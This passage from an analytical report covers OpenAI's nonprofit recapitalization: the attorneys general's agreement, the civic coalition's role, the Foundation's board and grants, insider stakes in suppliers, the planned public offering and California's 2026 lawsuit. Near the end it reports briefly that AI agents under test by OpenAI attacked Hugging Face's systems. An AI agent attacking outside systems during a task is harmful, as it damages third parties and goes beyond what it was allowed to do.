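| Independent valuation | A valuation of at least $97.4 billion that counted the right to direct OpenAI | A stake of about $130 billion; California relied on OpenAI's information, and Moelis advised Delaware |
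| Transfer of assets | All charitable assets to charities independent of OpenAI | No transfer |
| Independent board | Directors with no ties to OpenAI | One nonprofit-only director at once and a second within a year |
| Continuing oversight | Forensic accounting and a court-ordered account of the assets | Notice of major changes, public annual reports, and regular meetings with directors and executives |

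The state gained most from the terms in the last row. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. Not For Private Gain thought this might lead to more supervision in practice than under the old structure, even though the attorneys general now had less power over the company's ordinary business.

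### Reasons and reactions

Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" and that safety would come first. He also cited OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. Jennings said the terms reinforced "guardrails" while letting OpenAI remain a global innovator. Neither the MOU nor Jennings's statement mentions an independent foundation. The most likely explanation is that negotiation gave the two offices terms they could enforce, while a lawsuit to replace the board might have taken years and failed.

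According to the San Francisco Foundation, the coalition commended Bonta for listening to its concerns and showing a commitment to address conflicts of interest, but still objected to the valuation and to the nonprofit's lack of independence. Individual members were harsher. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Aguilar said the deal had not changed the company's influence over the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

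Robert Bartlett, who teaches law and business at Stanford, was more cautious. He told LAist that it was unusual for a minority shareholder to have such oversight and that the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role", but that whether this meant much would depend on who sat on the committee and how close they were to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. It regretted that the duty to put the mission first covered safety and security but not, for instance, lobbying.

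### How much the coalition changed

The coalition can reasonably claim some credit for OpenAI's reversal in May. In a letter to employees quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman gave "civic leaders" part of the credit. The coalition's petition was then less than a month old, and its signatories were among the state's most prominent civic leaders. But OpenAI had also been consulting others, including the members of its own philanthropic commission. Jennings's office attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and did not mention outside groups.

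OpenAI had other reasons to settle. According to Goldman, it had to restructure by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, so even a delay by the attorneys general would have been expensive. Musk was suing, and twelve former employees had asked to support his case in court. Not For Private Gain had publicly asked for the nonprofit to keep control. OpenAI may also have wanted the nonprofit to keep control for its own reasons. The Financial Times reported in February, two months before the petition, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against Musk's takeover bid.

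The coalition probably made it harder for Bonta to accept the December plan, and Not For Private Gain thanked it by name in November. The coalition is much less likely to have caused the reversal on its own. OpenAI agreed in May to continued nonprofit control, which Not For Private Gain had requested but the coalition had not, and both attorneys general had opened their inquiries before the coalition sent its first letter.

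## The first year under the agreement, to December 2026

The Foundation's powers over the company matter only if the people who hold them are willing to overrule it, which the coalition had always doubted. By December 2026, there was a year of appointments, grants and business deals to judge them by.

### The board and its safety committee

In its *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, the coalition counts 11 Foundation directors, only two of whom are not on the company's board. OpenAI's announcements confirm the count. In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors. All except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would join both boards. Paul Christiano, who studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests,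 joined only the Foundation's board on 9 September.

The coalition calls this "the bare minimum" and suspects that OpenAI wanted good publicity during an uproar over its safety practices. Numerically, the coalition is right. OpenAI appointed the second nonprofit-only director required by the MOU about six weeks before the deadline, while the number of people on both boards rose from seven to nine. But OpenAI had said it would take a sitting director off the company's board, and it instead chose Christiano, a newcomer with expertise in safety. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has evaluated AI models for the US government. He also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

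Kolter and Christiano, two of the Foundation's 11 directors, cannot do much by voting. If the board decides by simple majority, they would need four more votes to dismiss one of the company's directors, and the other nine are all company directors. Kolter and Christiano do attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers, so they can learn of a dispute early, object, and ask the Foundation's board to act.

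Kolter and Christiano have more weight on the safety committee, which Christiano also joined. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, among the committee's members. Both sit on the company's board, and D'Angelo is the only remaining director from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. If these four are the only members, Kolter and Christiano need just one more vote to halt a release.

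It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its power against the company. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it wrote that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", but it gave no example of the committee delaying a model or overruling managers. The lack of an example is weak evidence either way, because a committee can often get its way in private and a company has little reason to publicize being told to stop.

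To show that the committee is ineffective, the coalition says OpenAI removed the reference to safety from its mission statement and, "since then", dissolved four safety teams. The second claim gets some of the dates wrong, because OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the agreement existed. The closure of the Preparedness team in 2026 is more relevant, since the committee oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. To judge the committee by this closure, outsiders would need to know whether its members approved the decision, opposed it or heard of it afterwards. The report card also repeats Not For Private Gain's doubts about how much a few part-time directors can do.

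### What the Foundation has given away

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it was the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The filing puts the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion.

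The OpenAI Foundation's grants that year came to about $41 million, or about 0.025 percent of those assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation received its shares only in late October and cannot easily spend them while the company is private. Nearly all of the money went to 208 community organizations in the first round of the Foundation's People-First AI Fund. The Foundation later added $9.5 million in a second round and committed another $50 million for 2026.

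In March 2026, Taylor (2026) promised a larger sum in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*: at least $1 billion over the next year for curing diseases, jobs, local communities and "AI resilience", the Foundation's term for preparing society for the risks of AI. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Counted by approvals, this fulfills the promise, but it is only about 0.6 percent of the Foundation's assets. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is not a private foundation in tax law. It has promised $25 billion for disease research and AI resilience in the long run, but had set no timetable when it made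 its first grants.

The board makes the final decisions on grants. In the first round, it did so after outside advisers reviewed the applications, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). In June 2026 the Foundation still had no executive director. Three of the five senior staff Taylor named in March had worked at OpenAI. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, runs the AI resilience program. Another, former OpenAI vice president Anna Makanju, helps nonprofits adopt AI, which could also bring OpenAI customers.

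A conflict of interest would do the most harm in Zaremba's program, which plans to pay for independent tests of AI models and for stronger industry standards. Either could embarrass OpenAI or cost it money. In June the program was completing more than $130 million in grants for model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and children's use of AI. Zaremba has publicly urged rival developers to test one another's models, which someone protecting the company would be unlikely to do. The coalition has not identified a grant that the board refused in order to shield OpenAI. It objects to company directors making the choice, and a year of grants cannot resolve that objection.

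### Musk's trial and the coalition's letter of May 2026

Musk's lawsuit brought some of the coalition's arguments before a court, but Bonta, who represents the public in such cases as attorney general, had declined to join it in April 2025. Reuters reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Bonta's office did not think Musk had shown that joining the lawsuit would benefit the public. The office also thought Musk, who had just bid for OpenAI's charitable assets, wanted to use them for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure.

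The case went to trial in spring 2026, which made private messages and financial records public. On 6 May, during the trial, the coalition sent Bonta a new letter. According to its press release (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026), the coalition cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott to ask whether Microsoft had handpicked OpenAI's board. It also argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures by what they personally stood to gain, and that the trial record showed no proper accounting of the nonprofit's assets.

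The messages are evidence that Altman was in touch with Microsoft. They do not by themselves prove that Microsoft chose the directors, since a large investor may comment on candidates without deciding who is appointed. The coalition was fairly careful about this and wrote of "serious questions".

In the release, the coalition asked Bonta to have an independent party value the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed. It also asked him to examine whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the MOU protected those assets from conflicts of interest. The coalition had sought more in 2025. It still said it wanted an independent charity to control the assets, but neither request would have required Bonta to transfer them to a different charity.

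Aguilar added that OpenAI seemed to have "withheld important facts" when it sought Bonta's agreement. This is potentially the most serious charge in the release, because a material omission would free Bonta from his promise not to object to the recapitalization. But the release does not identify any fact that OpenAI withheld, and Bonta could hardly reopen the deal without one.

Musk lost later that month because he had sued too late, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust. Bonta was not a party to the case, so the finding that Musk sued too late does not determine what the state could claim.

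### Insiders' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers

The coalition wrote to Bonta again the week after the verdict, this time about the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. OpenAI had signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the MOU. Cerebras lists Altman, D'Angelo, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors on its website, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The coalition asked Bonta to investigate the contract, obtain the documents behind it and find out whether OpenAI had kept details from his office.

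In its report card the coalition added two more firms:

| Firm | Insider's interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras (AI chips) | Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares | A $20 billion contract |
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying electricity |
| Sierra (an AI startup) | Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, is chief executive | Membership of OpenAI's "Frontier Partner" program |

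Cerebras disclosed its ties to OpenAI's leaders when it filed to go public. Altman has more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to figures from the Musk case. He owns no shares in OpenAI itself, so he stands to gain more directly from OpenAI's purchases than from its earnings.

The coalition alleges that OpenAI broke the law and its own conflict-of-interest policy. It relies on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which restricts deals between a charity and its directors, or firms in which they have a material financial interest. Broadly, the section permits such a deal if it was fair and the other directors, knowing the facts, approved it in advance. Only two of the four Cerebras investors, Altman and D'Angelo, are Foundation directors. The section was also written for a charity's own dealings, so the coalition would have to persuade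 a court that it covers a purchase by the company.

The most important questions are whether Altman and D'Angelo told their colleagues about their shares and stayed out of the decision. Russell's report includes no answer from OpenAI. If OpenAI was already negotiating with Cerebras in October 2025, Bonta might reasonably ask why his office did not hear of it before signing the MOU. Others share the coalition's concern. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look into Altman's dealings, but none of this is a finding of wrongdoing.

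### The planned public offering

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public but had not settled on a date. An offering would make the Foundation's stake much easier to sell to fund grants. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the highest figure circulating that summer, a 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion. The company would probably issue new shares, which would reduce the Foundation's stake to 24.7 percent if they made up 5 percent of the enlarged total.

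If the Foundation sold shares to pay for grants, its control of the company would hardly change, because that depends on the Class N shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two of the coalition's members, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole economic stake and still control the company's board. This is nearly right, but selling would make it easier for the other shareholders to remove company directors whom the Foundation supports. They now need about nine-tenths of the votes the Foundation doesn't hold. They would need about three-quarters if it sold half its stake, and two-thirds if it sold everything. The Foundation could still appoint the replacements.

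In July, Aguilar and Bracy published a commentary in Fortune supporting the coalition's letter to the SEC. They wanted the SEC to delay the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks of its structure. One of these risks, they argued, was that the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price. This argument is in tension with the coalition's other complaint, that the Foundation is too close to the company to restrain it. Both can be true if the Foundation has real legal powers but its present directors are unlikely to use them. Investors would then face the risk that a court or a later board might take a different view.

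In the article's other main argument, Aguilar and Bracy write that "no independent appraiser confirmed" that the Foundation received fair value in the recapitalization. OpenAI answers that its board had independent financial advisers, and Moelis advised Delaware. The coalition can safely say only that nobody has published an independent appraisal.

The tax filing gives a value for the Foundation's rights to further shares, about which OpenAI had said very little. If the Foundation's existing shares, valued at $140.2 billion, were 26 percent of the company, the whole was worth about $540 billion, and the shares and rights together came to roughly 31 percent of that. This is more than the 26 percent that OpenAI usually quotes, though well short of the majority that Zvi Mowshowitz thought fair. But the figures are the Foundation's own, and they measure only what it received, not the value of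 the claim it gave up to profits above the caps.

A stock-market price would have the same limitation. The coalition still has good reason to want a valuation before the offering, because a mistake would be harder to correct afterwards. If an appraiser later found that the Foundation should have received another 5 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, someone would owe it $50 billion, and new shareholders who had no part in the original deal might bear some of the cost.

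The offering could also make the Foundation's job harder. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a preview of a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It concludes that unusual corporate structures do not withstand financial pressure, which public offerings intensify. OpenAI's directors will have to weigh their duties to public shareholders against the mission, and nine of them will have to do so on both boards.

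### California's response

Bonta's clearest response to the coalition came through a public records request. According to Aguilar and Bracy, his office confirmed that it had an "ongoing investigation" into OpenAI. They do not say what the investigation covers, so it may or may not concern the coalition's complaints.

The state's next moves were about safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By the end of September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November, he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

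The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that allows public officials to stop a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate supervision. Neither the caption nor the opening allegations rely on the MOU or on charitable-trust law. The unfair competition law could still support such a claim, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an unlawful business practice.

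Bonta's lawsuit seeks safeguards and penalties. Winning it would not in itself give the Foundation the new directors or larger stake that the coalition wanted. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If this is true, the MOU's provision for quarterly meetings did not give the state the information it needed about safety, which was supposed to be the agreement's strongest area.

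Bonta's decision to sue the Foundation is awkward for both sides. He treats the charity and the company as one "OpenAI", which fits the coalition's view that they are hardly separate but also fits OpenAI's position that the Foundation is in charge. Any penalty the Foundation had to pay would come out of the charitable assets Bonta is responsible for protecting.
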